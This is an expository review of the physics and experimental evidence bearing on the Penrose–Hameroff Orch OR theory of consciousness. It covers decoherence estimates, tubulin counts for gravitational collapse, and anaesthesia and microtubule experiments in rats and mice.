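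Penrose's proposal has survived experiments partly because it has no equations for how a collapse unfolds. Derakhshani and colleagues count this as a weakness. McQueen thinks it is reasonable to wait for better ideas, since the equations other physicists wrote predict unwanted radiation and conflict with relativity. That may justify further work on Penrose's proposal, but the proposal gains little support from experiments about which it makes no prediction.

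The part of the argument about the number of tubulins still applies to Penrose's version. By his own rule, the mass of a nucleus is spread over about 5×10^-12 metres, 2,000 times the radius he and Hameroff used. They acknowledge a large uncertainty about how spread out the nuclei are, but their figure of 2×10^10 tubulins assumes almost no spread.

The 1996 paper gives an energy of about Gm²r²/2a³ for a sphere that moves by much less than its own radius, where m is the sphere's mass, a is its radius and r is the distance it moves. With Gran Sasso's minimum of 5.4×10^-11 metres for a and 2.5 femtometres for r, the formula gives the same 4×10^23 tubulins that Derakhshani and colleagues found. With Penrose's 5×10^-12 metres for a, it gives 3×10^20, about three times as many tubulins as he and Hameroff think the whole brain contains. Physicists define E_G in different ways, and the most favourable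 definition would lower this to about 10^19, but nuclei in a warm protein are probably more spread out than those in cold germanium, which would raise it.

The original version of Orch OR needs far fewer tubulins. In that version, tubulins changed shape and their nuclei moved by 0.2 nanometres, so 4×10^13 tubulins are enough, even with Penrose's spread. Hameroff and Penrose switched to dipoles to avoid the problem of heat, but this removed most of the movement of mass that a gravitational collapse needs. The faster collapses they proposed in 2014 make the shortage worse, since a collapse after 10^-7 seconds takes 250,000 times as many tubulins as one after 25 milliseconds.

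## Whether quantum states could last long enough in a warm brain

Orch OR requires a large superposition to survive until gravity collapses it, which takes about 25 milliseconds in the original version of the theory. Brain tissue is warm and full of moving ions and water molecules. The best-known estimate of how long a microtubule could stay in superposition there is 10^-13 seconds. Hameroff and his colleagues have argued for much longer times, mostly by changing the inputs to the same formula.

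### How the surroundings destroy a superposition

Suppose an electric charge in a protein is in a superposition of two positions. The charge exerts a slightly different force on a nearby ion from each position, so the ion's motion soon depends on where the charge is. The ion then carries a record of the position, and the two parts of the superposition no longer interfere, even if nobody reads the record. Restoring the interference would require reversing the motion of the ion and of everything it has since collided with.

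Collisions with surrounding molecules and ions also destroy a superposition of two positions. At body temperature, a water molecule or a sodium ion has a quantum wavelength of about 0.03 nanometres. If the two positions are much further apart than this, a single collision is enough to destroy the superposition. If they are much closer, each collision has very little effect and the superposition lasts longer.

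An object can lose its superposition long before it loses much energy. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, gives the example of a tiny grain in a jar of water. It takes a great many collisions to slow the grain down, but only one to reveal where it is. Evidence that energy travels along a microtubule without loss would therefore not show that the microtubule stays in superposition.

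### Tegmark's calculation

Tegmark, a physicist, considered a kink in a microtubule, a place where the tubulins' electric dipoles switch from pointing one way along the tube to pointing the other. He supposed that the kink was in two places at once and asked how soon a single nearby ion would record which. The formula follows from four steps:

1. The kink carries a charge of N times the electron's charge q, and it pushes or pulls on an ion at distance a with a force of about KNq²/a². K is Coulomb's constant, 9×10^9 in standard units.
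2. If the kink were a distance s further along, the force would differ by about KNq²s/a³.
3. After a time τ, the ion's momentum therefore differs by KNq²sτ/a³, depending on where the kink is.
4. The ion records the difference once it is as large as the uncertainty in the ion's own momentum. Tegmark sets this at √(mkT), the typical momentum of an ion of mass m at temperature T.

Setting the two momenta equal gives the decoherence time:

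τ = a³√(mkT) / (KNq²s)

A larger charge or a wider separation shortens the time, and a greater distance from the ion lengthens it. Tegmark uses about 1,000 charges, most of them from calcium ions attached to the tubulins. He sets the separation at 24 nanometres, the width of a microtubule, and puts the ion 26 nanometres away. At 310 kelvin, these values give about 4×10^-14 seconds for a sodium ion, or 10^-13 to the nearest power of ten. The rounded figure is 250 billion times shorter than 25 milliseconds.

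Tegmark thinks the true time is even shorter. He left out collisions with water because supporters of the quantum theories had argued that water near microtubules is unusually ordered. He also counted only the nearest ion, although about 1,000 others are almost as close. His distance of 26 nanometres also seems too long, because he appears to have added the tube's diameter, instead of its radius, to the gap between ions. The correct distance is 14 nanometres, which reduces the time to about a sixth.

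Superpositions of whole neurons would disappear even sooner. In a neuron that was both firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would be on both sides of the membrane at once. Tegmark found that collisions would destroy this state in about 10^-20 seconds, and that the pull of nearby ions alone would do so in 10^-19 seconds. Even if only one ion crossed the membrane, the state would last just 10^-14 seconds.

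### The reply from Hameroff's side

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski (2002), in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules? Decoherence and Biological Feasibility*, accept the result for neurons, since Orch OR does not need a neuron to be both firing and not firing. But they say Tegmark's microtubule calculation is about a different theory. Orch OR puts individual tubulins in superposition, rather than the kink Tegmark considered, and the two positions of each atomic nucleus are only femtometres apart. They change four inputs to match Orch OR. The last column of the table gives the approximate effect of each change for a single tubulin.

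| Input | Tegmark | Hagan and colleagues | Effect on the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 24 nanometres | a few femtometres | 10 million times longer |
| Source of the force | about 1,000 charges | electric dipole of tubulin | 700 times longer |
| Distance to the nearest ion | 26 nanometres | 14 nanometres | 6 times shorter |
| Surrounding medium | no screening | reduces forces tenfold | 10 times longer |

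They replaced the charge with a dipole because nearby ions cancel most of tubulin's charge within about a nanometre. Tegmark had ignored this screening because the screening ions are also the closest ones, and so cause most of the decoherence.

Together the changes give about 4×10^-4 seconds for one tubulin. Hagan and colleagues report 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds, which is what the formula would give for a ring of 13 tubulins. In a review, Hameroff and Penrose (2014) quote that result as 10^-4 to 10^-3 seconds. By Hagan and colleagues' own figures, the superposition still ends 250 to 2,500 times too soon for a collapse after 25 milliseconds.

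To close this gap, Hagan and colleagues relied on the actin gel that Hameroff and Penrose have since set aside. If the gel ordered the water around bundles of microtubules and kept disturbances hundreds of nanometres away, the quantum states would last between 10^-2 and 10^-1 seconds, which is long enough. But the studies Hagan and colleagues cite found only several layers of ordered water on such surfaces, and several more that were partly ordered.

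### Why the corrected times are too long

Most of the improvement comes from the change in separation, which is hard to justify. The nuclei move two or three femtometres, and that distance matters for gravity. But ions respond to electric charge, and in the current version of Orch OR the nuclei move because an electron shifts by about a nanometre. With one electron charge, a separation of one nanometre and the other inputs that Hagan and colleagues prefer, Tegmark's formula gives a decoherence time of 1.5×10^-9 seconds.

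That is still the time for one tubulin, but the theory needs a vast number of them in one joint state. If each tubulin has its own nearby ions, any of those ions can destroy the joint superposition. By Tegmark's method, a superposition of two overall arrangements then lasts for a time inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tubulins. The table applies this to both versions of the theory, using the numbers of tubulins that Hameroff and Penrose's assumptions imply.

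| Version of Orch OR | Tubulins | Time needed (seconds) | Time available if nuclei matter | Time available if electrons matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2×10^10 | 2.5×10^-2 | 3×10^-9 | 10^-14 |
| Fast collapses with beats | 5×10^16 | 10^-8 | 2×10^-12 | 7×10^-18 |

Some entangled states last longer than this kind, so the figures aren't firm limits. But they show that faster collapses help less than Hameroff and Penrose suggest, because a faster collapse needs more tubulins, which shorten the time the state can last.

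Hagan and colleagues also point out that the formula assumes the ions hardly move before decoherence is complete. This is reasonable over 10^-13 seconds, but not over the 10^-4 seconds of their own result. In that time a sodium ion in water diffuses nearly a micrometre, about 40 times the width of a microtubule, so the formula is unreliable for times that long.

### The argument about temperature

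In Tegmark's formula, the lifetime τ of a superposition grows with the square root of the temperature T, so a superposition lasts longer in a warmer brain. Hagan and colleagues object that experimenters see the opposite, and that the formula would rule out quantum states near absolute zero, where they are easiest to maintain.

Rosa and Faber answered this objection two years later in *Quantum Models of Mind*. The formula assumes that the uncertainty in the ion's position is much smaller than its distance from the microtubule. This assumption fails near absolute zero, where the correct formula gives a longer decoherence time as the temperature falls. At body temperature, the uncertainty Tegmark used is about 0.008 nanometres, so the assumption easily holds.

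The odd dependence on temperature comes from an assumption that favours quantum theories. Tegmark assumed that the ion had the smallest uncertainty in position that quantum mechanics allows at each temperature. Ions in warm fluid could be in many more places, and they collide more often, so real decoherence should be faster than his formula predicts.

Rosa and Faber also recalculated the dipole version with a separation of 24 nanometres and got 10^-10 seconds. (Their table gives 10^-16, but the inputs support the longer time.) They concluded that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence. They still suggested a quantum theory of the brain, in which decoherence rather than gravitational collapse ends each quantum state and produces consciousness. They acknowledged that this would remove Penrose's reason for thinking the mind is non-computable.

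### The missing switch

Even a perfectly isolated tubulin could not be used for quantum computing unless it had two suitable states to switch between. In the original theory, tubulin switches by changing shape, a mechanism that McKemmish, Reimers and colleagues examined in 2009. They summarise their objections in *The revised Penrose–Hameroff orchestrated objective-reduction proposal for human consciousness* (Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues, 2013), a journal comment published alongside Hameroff and Penrose's review.

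A qubit must be able to move back and forth between its states without leaving a trace, as a vibrating molecule can. But the change in tubulin's shape involves the breakdown of GTP, which is irreversible.

In their review, Hameroff and Penrose use dipoles instead of changes in shape. The electric dipoles come from London forces, the weak attractions between molecules that arise when their electron clouds shift together. McKemmish and colleagues had objected that the electrons in a benzene ring already spread around the whole ring, so they have no separate positions to switch between. Hameroff and Penrose agree about a single ring but say that two or more rings can form the necessary dipoles, and that tubulin contains long rows of these rings.

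Reimers and colleagues reply that these dipoles are brief fluctuations, not lasting states. To make a qubit out of them, Hameroff and Penrose would have to say exactly what its two states are, how the qubits become entangled and what keeps them coherent long enough. The review also mentions magnetic dipoles and nuclear spins without answering these questions. Reimers and colleagues add that quantum states involving the motion of electrons usually last between 10^-14 and 3×10^-11 seconds, and the longest of these is about 800 million times too short.

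This objection doesn't depend on any of the disputed inputs to Tegmark's formula. It also explains why the dispute over them is hard to settle, since nobody can calculate a reliable decoherence time for a qubit that has no exact description.

### Energy from the cell

Hameroff and Penrose expect the cell to supply energy that keeps the tubulins in step. They rely on an idea the physicist Herbert Fröhlich proposed in 1968. A large molecule can vibrate in many ways, each with its own frequency. If energy enters above a threshold rate, the excess collects in the slowest vibration, as *Hamiltonian Dynamics and Fundamental Phenomena in Biophysics* explains. That vibration can then become a strong collective motion even in a warm molecule.

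Reimers and colleagues calculated what this would take in a microtubule. Fröhlich's equations resemble those for a Bose–Einstein condensate, in which many cold atoms share one quantum state. But the researchers found that the resulting vibration would be extremely incoherent and would require parts of the system to be hotter than 500 kelvin, well above the boiling point of water, while the rest stayed at room temperature. They accepted that a weak, entirely classical form of the effect could explain the vibrations of 8 million cycles per second that others had reported in microtubules.

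Hameroff and Penrose object that this study modelled a microtubule as a single line of tubulins. Another group modelled a two-dimensional surface and found strong vibrations where other proteins attach. Hameroff and Penrose also say that experiments on real microtubules have since superseded the simulations. More recently, *Non-linearity, complexity, and quantization concepts in biology* reports growing experimental evidence for Fröhlich's effect in several proteins.

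The effect may well occur in living cells, but it would not preserve the superpositions of different states that Orch OR needs for quantum computing. Many molecules vibrating in step make a regular wave, much like a sound wave, which a classical computer can simulate. The same distinction weakens Hagan and colleagues' comparison with lasers, which stay coherent at room temperature because energy constantly flows into them. That energy replaces lost light with more of the same, but it cannot restore a particular superposition once interaction with the surroundings has destroyed it.

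### Error correction and topological protection

Engineers can make quantum information last longer than the qubits that hold it by spreading one qubit's worth of information over many physical qubits and repeatedly comparing groups of them. The comparisons reveal where an error occurred without revealing the stored information, so the machine can correct it. This works only if errors are rare. One of the most error-tolerant schemes requires an error rate below roughly 1 percent per step.

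Hagan and colleagues suggest that microtubules do something similar. Some error-correcting schemes arrange qubits on a doughnut-shaped surface, and a microtubule also has paths that run in different directions. Computation might run along its length while error correction runs around it in spirals. The numbers of rows in the left-handed and right-handed spirals are consecutive numbers in the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Penrose has suggested that this arrangement might be the best for correcting errors.

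The shape alone protects nothing, however. Something has to compare the tubulins, interpret the results and make the repairs, and nobody has identified any part of the cell that does this. Whether it could work even in principle depends on which decoherence time is right:

- If a tubulin stays in superposition for 10^-4 seconds and switches every 10^-7 seconds, as Hameroff assumes, about 0.1 percent of steps go wrong. Error correction could cope with that.
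- If it stays in superposition for 10^-13 seconds, a million decoherence times pass during one switch. The 20 billion tubulins in a collapse would also produce about 2×10^23 errors per second. Erasing one bit for each error would take at least 600 watts, 30 times the brain's power supply.

Error correction can therefore prolong a superposition that already lasts fairly long, but not one as brief as Tegmark calculated. *Non-Equilibrium Quantum Brain Dynamics* faults him for ignoring error correction and the brain's constant supply of energy, but does not identify a mechanism fast enough to change the result. It also criticises his figure of 10^-20 seconds, which is for firing neurons, not microtubules.

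Topological protection comes from features of a whole pattern that small local changes can't remove. For example, jostling can move a kink in a microtubule, but removing it would require flipping every dipole on one side. Despite this stability, a passing ion can record the kink's position without disturbing it much. Tegmark's calculation was about a stable kink of this kind in two places at once.

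### Photosynthesis as a precedent

Hameroff and Penrose's best evidence that warm tissue can support quantum states came from photosynthesis. Plants, algae and some bacteria absorb light with groups of pigment molecules held in a protein, which pass the energy to where the cell can use it. In 2007 researchers reported signs that energy travels as a quantum wave through one such complex from bacteria at 77 kelvin. Others later reported similar signs in marine algae at room temperature.

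The algal protein holds eight pigment molecules. Researchers hit it with a 25-femtosecond laser pulse (a femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds) and saw the energy oscillate for about 400 femtoseconds between molecules about 2 nanometres apart. Many people took this as proof that one excitation was spread across several molecules in a superposition, and that this made photosynthesis more efficient.

Later work cast doubt on that interpretation. Echternach (2026) acknowledges in *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* that researchers now attribute part of the signal to molecular vibrations mixed with electron motion. Such vibrations can make a signal oscillate for longer than a purely electronic superposition lasts. *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* (2025) estimates that coherence lasts up to 100 femtoseconds in photosynthesis and that decoherence takes 1 to 100 femtoseconds in microtubules,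 and treats the two estimates as consistent.

A hundred femtoseconds is 10^-13 seconds, the same as Tegmark's figure for microtubules. Photosynthesis shows that warmth and water don't rule out quantum effects in biology, but it doesn't support the much longer times Orch OR needs. Even 400 femtoseconds is about 60 billion times shorter than 25 milliseconds. In the algae, one excitation also spreads over just a few molecules and a few nanometres, while a collapse in Orch OR involves billions of tubulins in thousands of neurons.

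Bird navigation, another of Hameroff and Penrose's examples, may be a closer match for the magnetic version of their theory. It is thought to depend on pairs of electron spins, whose quantum states can last much longer because spins interact weakly with passing charges. But these states last partly because spins move so little charge and mass, and gravitational collapse requires the movement of mass.

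### Recent theories of microtubules as quantum devices

Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos (2025), in *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation*, ask whether microtubules could work as quantum computers, setting aside the Penrose–Hameroff account of consciousness. They model the inside of the tube as a cavity that traps electromagnetic energy as a pair of mirrors traps light. Ordered water in the cavity exchanges energy with the tubulins' dipoles, and they calculate that the resulting entangled states last about 10^-6 seconds.

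In their model, a signal from outside puts part of the microtubule network into a superposition of possible routes. The network settles on the most efficient route before the superposition ends, and stable waves then carry the signal along that route without losing energy. Proteins that link neighbouring microtubules act as logic gates. The unit of information is a "quDit", which is like a qubit but has more than two states.

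Mavromatos and Nanopoulos had reached figures similar to the 10^-6 second estimate before Tegmark's paper, and he had disputed them. The estimate depends on ordered water filling the tube. Echternach, who is sympathetic to quantum effects in microtubules, expects only the water close to the walls to be unusual, and thinks that most of the 15-nanometre channel contains fairly ordinary water. Even 10^-6 seconds is 25,000 times too short for the original Orch OR. Mavromatos and colleagues, citing the algae, argue that a few hundred femtoseconds would be enough for their own purpose of choosing a route. This much more modest claim would make the quantum stage a brief part of an otherwise classical process.

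Experimenters can test the model. If the cavity works as described, a microtubule's absorption spectrum should show Rabi splitting, in which one peak divides into two because the cavity and the dipoles exchange energy faster than they lose it. Mavromatos and colleagues would regard this as strong support for the model.

In another group of models, the energy of one photon spreads over a microtubule's network of tryptophans. Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective*, warn that this spread isn't necessarily quantum. If the energy has some chance of being at each of 100 places, it may be in a superposition of all of them or in one unknown place, and the probabilities are the same either way. To tell these cases apart, modellers have to calculate the interference between places. They should also include the random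 disturbances from heat that the existing models leave out.

*Consciousness and spintronic coherence in microtubules* suggests that electron spins in microtubules could synchronize spontaneously, as atoms do in a Bose–Einstein condensate. But it describes such a condensate as behaving like a coherent, classical wave, so the proposal has the same problem as Fröhlich's vibrations.

Echternach makes a more cautious case, citing measurements of water in channels about 1.5 nanometres high between sheets of boron nitride and graphite. Along the channel, the water weakened electric forces about 14 times as much as ordinary water does. If water near tubulin's tryptophans behaved the same way, he estimates, superpositions there could last 2×10^-11 seconds instead of 10^-13. He calls this similarity the most important untested assumption in his argument. Tubulin's surface is rough and highly charged,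 unlike the flat sheets.

He also calculates as if Tegmark's figure included screening by ordinary water, but it includes none. Putting the measured value directly into Tegmark's formula gives about 10^-10 seconds, which is 250 million times shorter than 25 milliseconds.

Echternach points out that nobody has directly measured how long a superposition lasts in an intact microtubule. He proposes measuring this with pairs of very short laser pulses, a method used to study photosynthesis. If he is right, the signal should oscillate for tens of picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and the oscillations should depend on the water around the tryptophans.

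## What experiments on microtubules and anaesthesia have found

Supporters of Orch OR rely on indirect evidence. Some comes from purified microtubules exposed to ultraviolet light or electrical signals, and bears on the claim that microtubules work very fast or by quantum means. The rest comes mostly from animals under anaesthesia, and bears on the claim that behaviour depends on what microtubules do.

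### Why anaesthesia is central to the theory

An anaesthetic gas can remove consciousness while much of the brain's electrical activity continues. Identifying the molecules the gas acts on would give researchers a clue to what consciousness depends on. Hameroff thinks the gas settles in the oily regions inside tubulin and disturbs the dipoles there.

Michael Wiest is a neuroscientist at Wellesley College who defends the theory. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, argues that anaesthetic gases have one main target, for these reasons:

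- The more easily a gas dissolves in olive oil, the lower the dose that works. This pattern, the Meyer–Overton correlation, holds for doses that differ by several powers of ten.
- The effective dose of a gas is similar in very different animals, even though their ion channels differ.
- Doses add up. Isoflurane strongly affects the receptors for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory chemical, and cyclopropane hardly does. Yet half a dose of one plus half a dose of the other works like a full dose.

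Wiest also cites a 2008 analysis by Edmond Eger and colleagues, who found that no known combination of ion channels explained all the data. They did not rule out microtubules.

These patterns are puzzling, but they are not specific evidence for tubulin. Wiest himself says that the gases bind in oily pockets in many proteins. Eger and colleagues also analysed immobility, which is the lack of movement in response to a painful stimulus. Immobility depends largely on the spinal cord, so it may have a different cause from unconsciousness. Wiest adds that the same gases slow or stop movement in plants and single-celled organisms, which have microtubules but no neurons. But those organisms also have membranes and mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, and anaesthetics may act on these too.

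### The established account

Most researchers think anaesthetics work through several targets, mainly receptors and ion channels in neurons' membranes. One of these, the GABA-A receptor, is a channel that opens when GABA binds to it, which usually makes the neuron less likely to fire. According to a 2026 review, *General anesthesia and depth of anesthesia (DoA) evaluation methods in laboratory animals*, isoflurane acts mainly by strengthening the currents through these receptors and making the inhibitory signals last longer. Some mutations in the receptor weaken the drug's effect.

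The receptors probably don't explain all of anaesthesia. Quintana, Morgan and colleagues (2012), in *Altered Anesthetic Sensitivity of Mice Lacking Ndufs4*, note that experiments on whole animals have not shown that GABA-A receptors and NMDA receptors, another common candidate, are the only targets. They add that defects in part of the mitochondria can make both worms and children unusually sensitive to anaesthetic gases. But it is weak evidence against the receptor account if mice still fall unconscious when they have a mutation that makes some GABA-A receptors insensitive to many anaesthetics. Lor, Perouansky and Pearce (2020), in *Isoflurane Potentiation of GABAA Receptors Is Reduced but Not Eliminated*, found that isoflurane still strengthened the currents through the mutated receptors, though less than usual.

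Isoflurane also activates neurons that promote sleep and reduces the release of chemicals at synapses. Microtubules could be another of its targets. Wiest accepts that GABA receptors contribute to anaesthesia, because mice without working ones are somewhat resistant to isoflurane. He and his critics therefore disagree about how much microtubules contribute, and whether they do so through quantum effects.

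### Light from networks of tryptophan

The tryptophans in tubulin absorb ultraviolet light and emit some of the energy as fluorescence. Superradiance makes them emit it faster, which leaves less time for the energy to turn into heat. It should therefore raise the quantum yield, the number of photons emitted per photon absorbed.

Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024) tested this with protein from pig brains in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*. They compared free tryptophan, separate tubulin dimers and whole microtubules in solution, and averaged five fresh preparations of each. The table gives tryptophan's quantum yield, in percent, at two wavelengths of light.

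| Sample | 280 nanometres | 295 nanometres |
|---|---|---|
| Free tryptophan | 12.4 ± 1.1 | 11.4 ± 1.1 |
| Tubulin dimers | 10.6 ± 0.6 | 10.9 ± 1.3 |
| Microtubules | 17.6 ± 2.1 | 14.7 ± 1.6 |

The rise in yield from dimers to microtubules is probably real. Microtubules scatter light, which can look like absorption and make the yield seem too low. The researchers therefore estimated the scattering and subtracted it. Without this correction, the yield at 280 nanometres was still 15.7 percent. But the rise is smaller at 295 nanometres, where almost nothing except tryptophan absorbs light, and the error margins there nearly overlap.

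It is less clear that superradiance caused the rise. The yield also goes up if the molecules lose energy as heat more slowly. Babcock and colleagues measured how bright the fluorescence was but not how long it lasted, and both are needed to tell these explanations apart. They consider slower heat loss unlikely because the yield fell when tryptophan was part of a tubulin dimer, which suggests that the protein speeds up the loss. However, their model had predicted a small rise at that step.

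The largest effects come from simulations. Babcock and colleagues modelled more than 100,000 tryptophans in a centriole, a barrel of 27 microtubules that helps to organise cell division. In a perfectly regular centriole, the brightest shared state released its energy about 3,600 times as fast as one tryptophan. When they varied the energies of the tryptophans by about as much as heat would, the factor fell to about 20. Scattered light and impurities prevented them from testing the larger structures in the laboratory. Kurian's estimate of brain compute builds on this work.

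Superradiance does not have to be quantum either, since radio aerials driven in step also emit more strongly together than separately. Echternach reports that, in two 2026 reviews of the field, the central open question is whether the measurements on microtubules require a quantum explanation or classical physics is enough.

Even a clear demonstration of superradiance would support only the claim that something fast happens in microtubules. Babcock and colleagues supplied the ultraviolet light themselves. Living cells under chemical stress emit extremely faint light, some of it ultraviolet, but the researchers say the connection between this light and tryptophan networks is far from clear.

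### Energy that moves through microtubules

In *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (2023), Kalra, Benny and colleagues, including Hameroff, Penrose and Tuszynski, measured how far the energy of an absorbed photon travels before it is lost. They attached a dye to some of the tubulins in pig-brain microtubules. When energy from an excited tryptophan reaches the dye, the tryptophan stops glowing. The more dye they added, the sooner the glow faded, and they calculated the distance from the rate of this change.

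"Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules" reported that electronic energy travelled 6.6 nanometres in microtubules and about 4 nanometres in free tubulin. A simulation based on the standard theory of energy transfer gave at most 1.5 nanometres. The researchers then added an anaesthetic at 50 micromoles per litre and repeated the measurement three to five times. The distance in microtubules fell by about 16 percent with etomidate, to 5.6 nanometres, and by about 13 percent with isoflurane, to 5.8 nanometres.

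These are the experiments most often cited as proof of quantum states in microtubules. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (Roeloffs and Tuszynski, 2026) describes them as showing quantum states that last up to 5 nanoseconds at room temperature. But that is how long the molecules stay excited. Any fluorescent molecule stays excited for a while, and the energy could hop at random from one molecule to the next throughout that time.

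The calculation can't settle the matter either, because Kalra and colleagues used an equation for diffusion, which is movement by random steps. Standard theory underestimates the distance, but the researchers suggest several possible reasons. For example, the theory treats each molecule as a point, which may be inaccurate when molecules are very close together.

The effect is also not specific to anaesthetics. Picrotoxin, which causes convulsions, also hindered the movement of energy in further experiments that Kalra and colleagues mention without giving full results. If a drug that overexcites the brain has the same effect as drugs that shut it down, the effect can't by itself explain unconsciousness. Etomidate is also far more potent than isoflurane, so if reduced energy movement caused anaesthesia, equal concentrations should reduce it by very different amounts, but the reductions were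 nearly equal. Kalra and colleagues suggest that the drugs weaken the electrical coupling between tryptophans. In their simulations, the drugs showed only weak to moderate binding, with no preferred site.

The distance of 6.6 nanometres is shorter than one tubulin dimer, so these experiments don't show a signal travelling along a microtubule. Kalra and colleagues think living things are unlikely to use tubulin to harvest light.

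### Electrical resonances

Bandyopadhyay's group has made the strongest claims about signals in microtubules. The researchers apply alternating electrical signals to single microtubules extracted from brains and look for resonances, which are frequencies at which the response is unusually strong. Since 2013 they have reported resonances at up to trillions of cycles per second. Ma and Wang describe the pattern as groups of three peaks, each made of three smaller peaks, that repeats across these frequencies.

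The group has also studied living neurons grown in a dish. It reported that oscillations in microtubules matched the firing of the same neuron and its neighbours better than the membrane voltage did, and that driving microtubules at their resonant frequencies changed the voltage between neighbouring neurons. If these findings are correct, they are the best available evidence that microtubules process information, and they suggest that this processing can affect neural signals.

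Other laboratories need to confirm the results, especially because the group uses its own unusual probes to record very fast, weak signals next to much larger ones. Ma and Wang, who are fairly sympathetic to this line of research, wrote in April 2026 that the stability and reproducibility of the effects had yet to be independently established.

The resonances may be classical, like those of a guitar string, even if other laboratories confirm them. Sergi and colleagues cite work on microtubule resonances as evidence that coherence lasts between 10^-6 and 10^-4 seconds, but a resonance can last that long without any superposition. To show a quantum effect, experimenters would have to find interference between two states or some other result that a classical oscillation can't produce.

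### The rat experiment

If anaesthetics act on microtubules, drugs that bind to microtubules might change how well anaesthetics work. Earlier evidence for this was suggestive but mixed. In a 2015 study of breast cancer surgery, patients who had received taxanes, which stabilise microtubules, needed more opioid painkillers than other patients, and their blood pressure rose more when the surgeon made the first cut. But the two groups needed similar amounts of anaesthetic.

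Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested the idea more directly in Wiest's laboratory. They put eight male rats in a chamber with 4 percent isoflurane and timed how long each took to lose its righting reflex, which normally makes a rat turn over when it is on its back. They counted a rat as unconscious once it failed to turn over within 30 seconds. After three to six sessions, they injected each rat with epothilone B, a microtubule stabiliser that reaches the brain, and ran eight to eleven more sessions. The people who timed the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

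Seven of the eight rats took longer to lose the reflex after receiving the drug. The average delay was 69 seconds, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 37 to 109 seconds and a p-value of 0.0016. When the researchers left out eight outliers, all from sessions after the drug, the interval fell to 13 to 43 seconds.

The main weakness is that all the drug sessions came after the control sessions. Rats can become tolerant to isoflurane, so they might have taken longer to lose consciousness in the later sessions even without the drug. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could add up to 40 seconds, and concluded that it could not explain the 69-second delay. But 40 seconds would explain nearly all of the delay that remains when the unusual values are excluded.

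The control group also gives reason for doubt. Four rats that never received epothilone took 69 seconds longer at the end of about 70 days of sessions than at the beginning. After a break of 41 days, they had sessions every 2.65 days on average, and their times rose by 4.5 seconds per day. The treated rats' times rose at the same rate after the injection. Over the 16 days that Khan and colleagues used in their calculation, that rate adds up to 72 seconds. Tolerance may not have caused the delay, since the control rats were older and had already gone through many sessions, and other estimates from the same data suggest little tolerance or even growing sensitivity. But the experiment can't separate tolerance from the effect of the drug.

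If epothilone did cause the delay, several classical explanations fit as well as a quantum one:

- A drug that changes transport along microtubules could change how neurons respond to isoflurane.
- A drug that affects breathing or blood flow could change how quickly the gas reaches the brain. Khan and colleagues did not report measuring either.
- Epothilone acts on microtubules in every kind of cell, and cells other than neurons affect anaesthesia. In *Microglia facilitate and stabilize the response to general anesthesia*, researchers report that mice without microglia, the brain's immune cells, lost consciousness later and woke sooner.
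- Anaesthetics can themselves change microtubules through ordinary chemistry. *Transient changes in white matter microstructure during general anesthesia* (2021) describes studies in which anaesthetics activated an enzyme that attaches phosphate to tau, a protein that helps hold microtubules together. A stabilising drug might counteract this.

Khan and colleagues accept that their results may be consistent with classical theories of consciousness. They argue that the results still favour microtubule theories, which predicted an effect, while classical theories made no prediction.

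### Conflicting results in mice

That argument is weaker if the effect changes direction from one drug to another. Li, You and colleagues (2025), in *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, gave groups of 11 or 12 male mice one of four drugs for two to five weeks. They then raised the concentration of isoflurane in small steps and found the level at which half the mice in each group lost the righting reflex. Unlike the rat study, this one had separate control groups, which received only salt water.

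| Drug | Action | Isoflurane with drug (percent) | Isoflurane without drug (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | Stabilises microtubules | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Paclitaxel | Stabilises microtubules | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Vinblastine | Breaks down microtubules | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Morphine | Acts mainly on opioid receptors | 1.16 | 0.97 |

If the rat result reflects a general rule, drugs that stabilise microtubules should make mice harder to anaesthetise. Epothilone D, a stabiliser closely related to the drug in the rat study, made them easier to anaesthetise, and so did vinblastine, which destabilises microtubules. Paclitaxel, another stabiliser, made mice slightly harder to anaesthetise, but little of it reaches the brain. Morphine increased resistance the most. It changes some microtubule proteins, but it also acts on opioid receptors and GABA signalling, so resistance to isoflurane doesn't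 necessarily indicate an effect on microtubules.

Ma and Wang say that this study broadly replicated the rat result. It found that microtubule-binding drugs change sensitivity to isoflurane, but it contradicted the prediction that stabilisers make anaesthesia slower or harder to induce. Differences in species, dose and length of treatment might explain the conflict.

The mouse study also has weaknesses. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they should have given the control mice the liquids used to dissolve epothilone D and paclitaxel, instead of only salt water. Under anaesthesia, the mice on epothilone D also had more carbon dioxide and acid in their blood, which may mean that the drug affected their breathing.

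### Evidence for quantum effects elsewhere in the brain

Supporters also cite experiments that don't involve microtubules. In 2022, Christian Kerskens and David López-Pérez scanned awake people with a form of magnetic resonance imaging designed to suppress ordinary signals. They found small signals in step with the heartbeat and concluded that something there had entangled the nuclear spins of the brain's water. The signals were weaker during sleep, and related work linked them to short-term memory.

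Wiest calls this strong evidence and says that the main critic, Warren, offered no classical explanation. But Ma and Wang report that Warren suggested several, including the pulsing of the brain and the flow of fluid with each heartbeat. Ma and Wang also found no independent replication. Even if the signals are quantum, researchers would still have to show that the signals are related to microtubules.

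Experiments with isotopes are more promising, because isotopes of an element behave almost identically in chemical reactions but can differ in nuclear spin. In 2018, researchers reported that xenon atoms with nuclear spin were weaker anaesthetics in mice than those without it. This may be a real quantum effect, but Ma and Wang note that it could come from reactions between pairs of molecules with unpaired electrons, as in bird navigation. A similar test in 2020, of a rival theory in which the nuclear spins of phosphorus store quantum information, found no difference between two isotopes of calcium.

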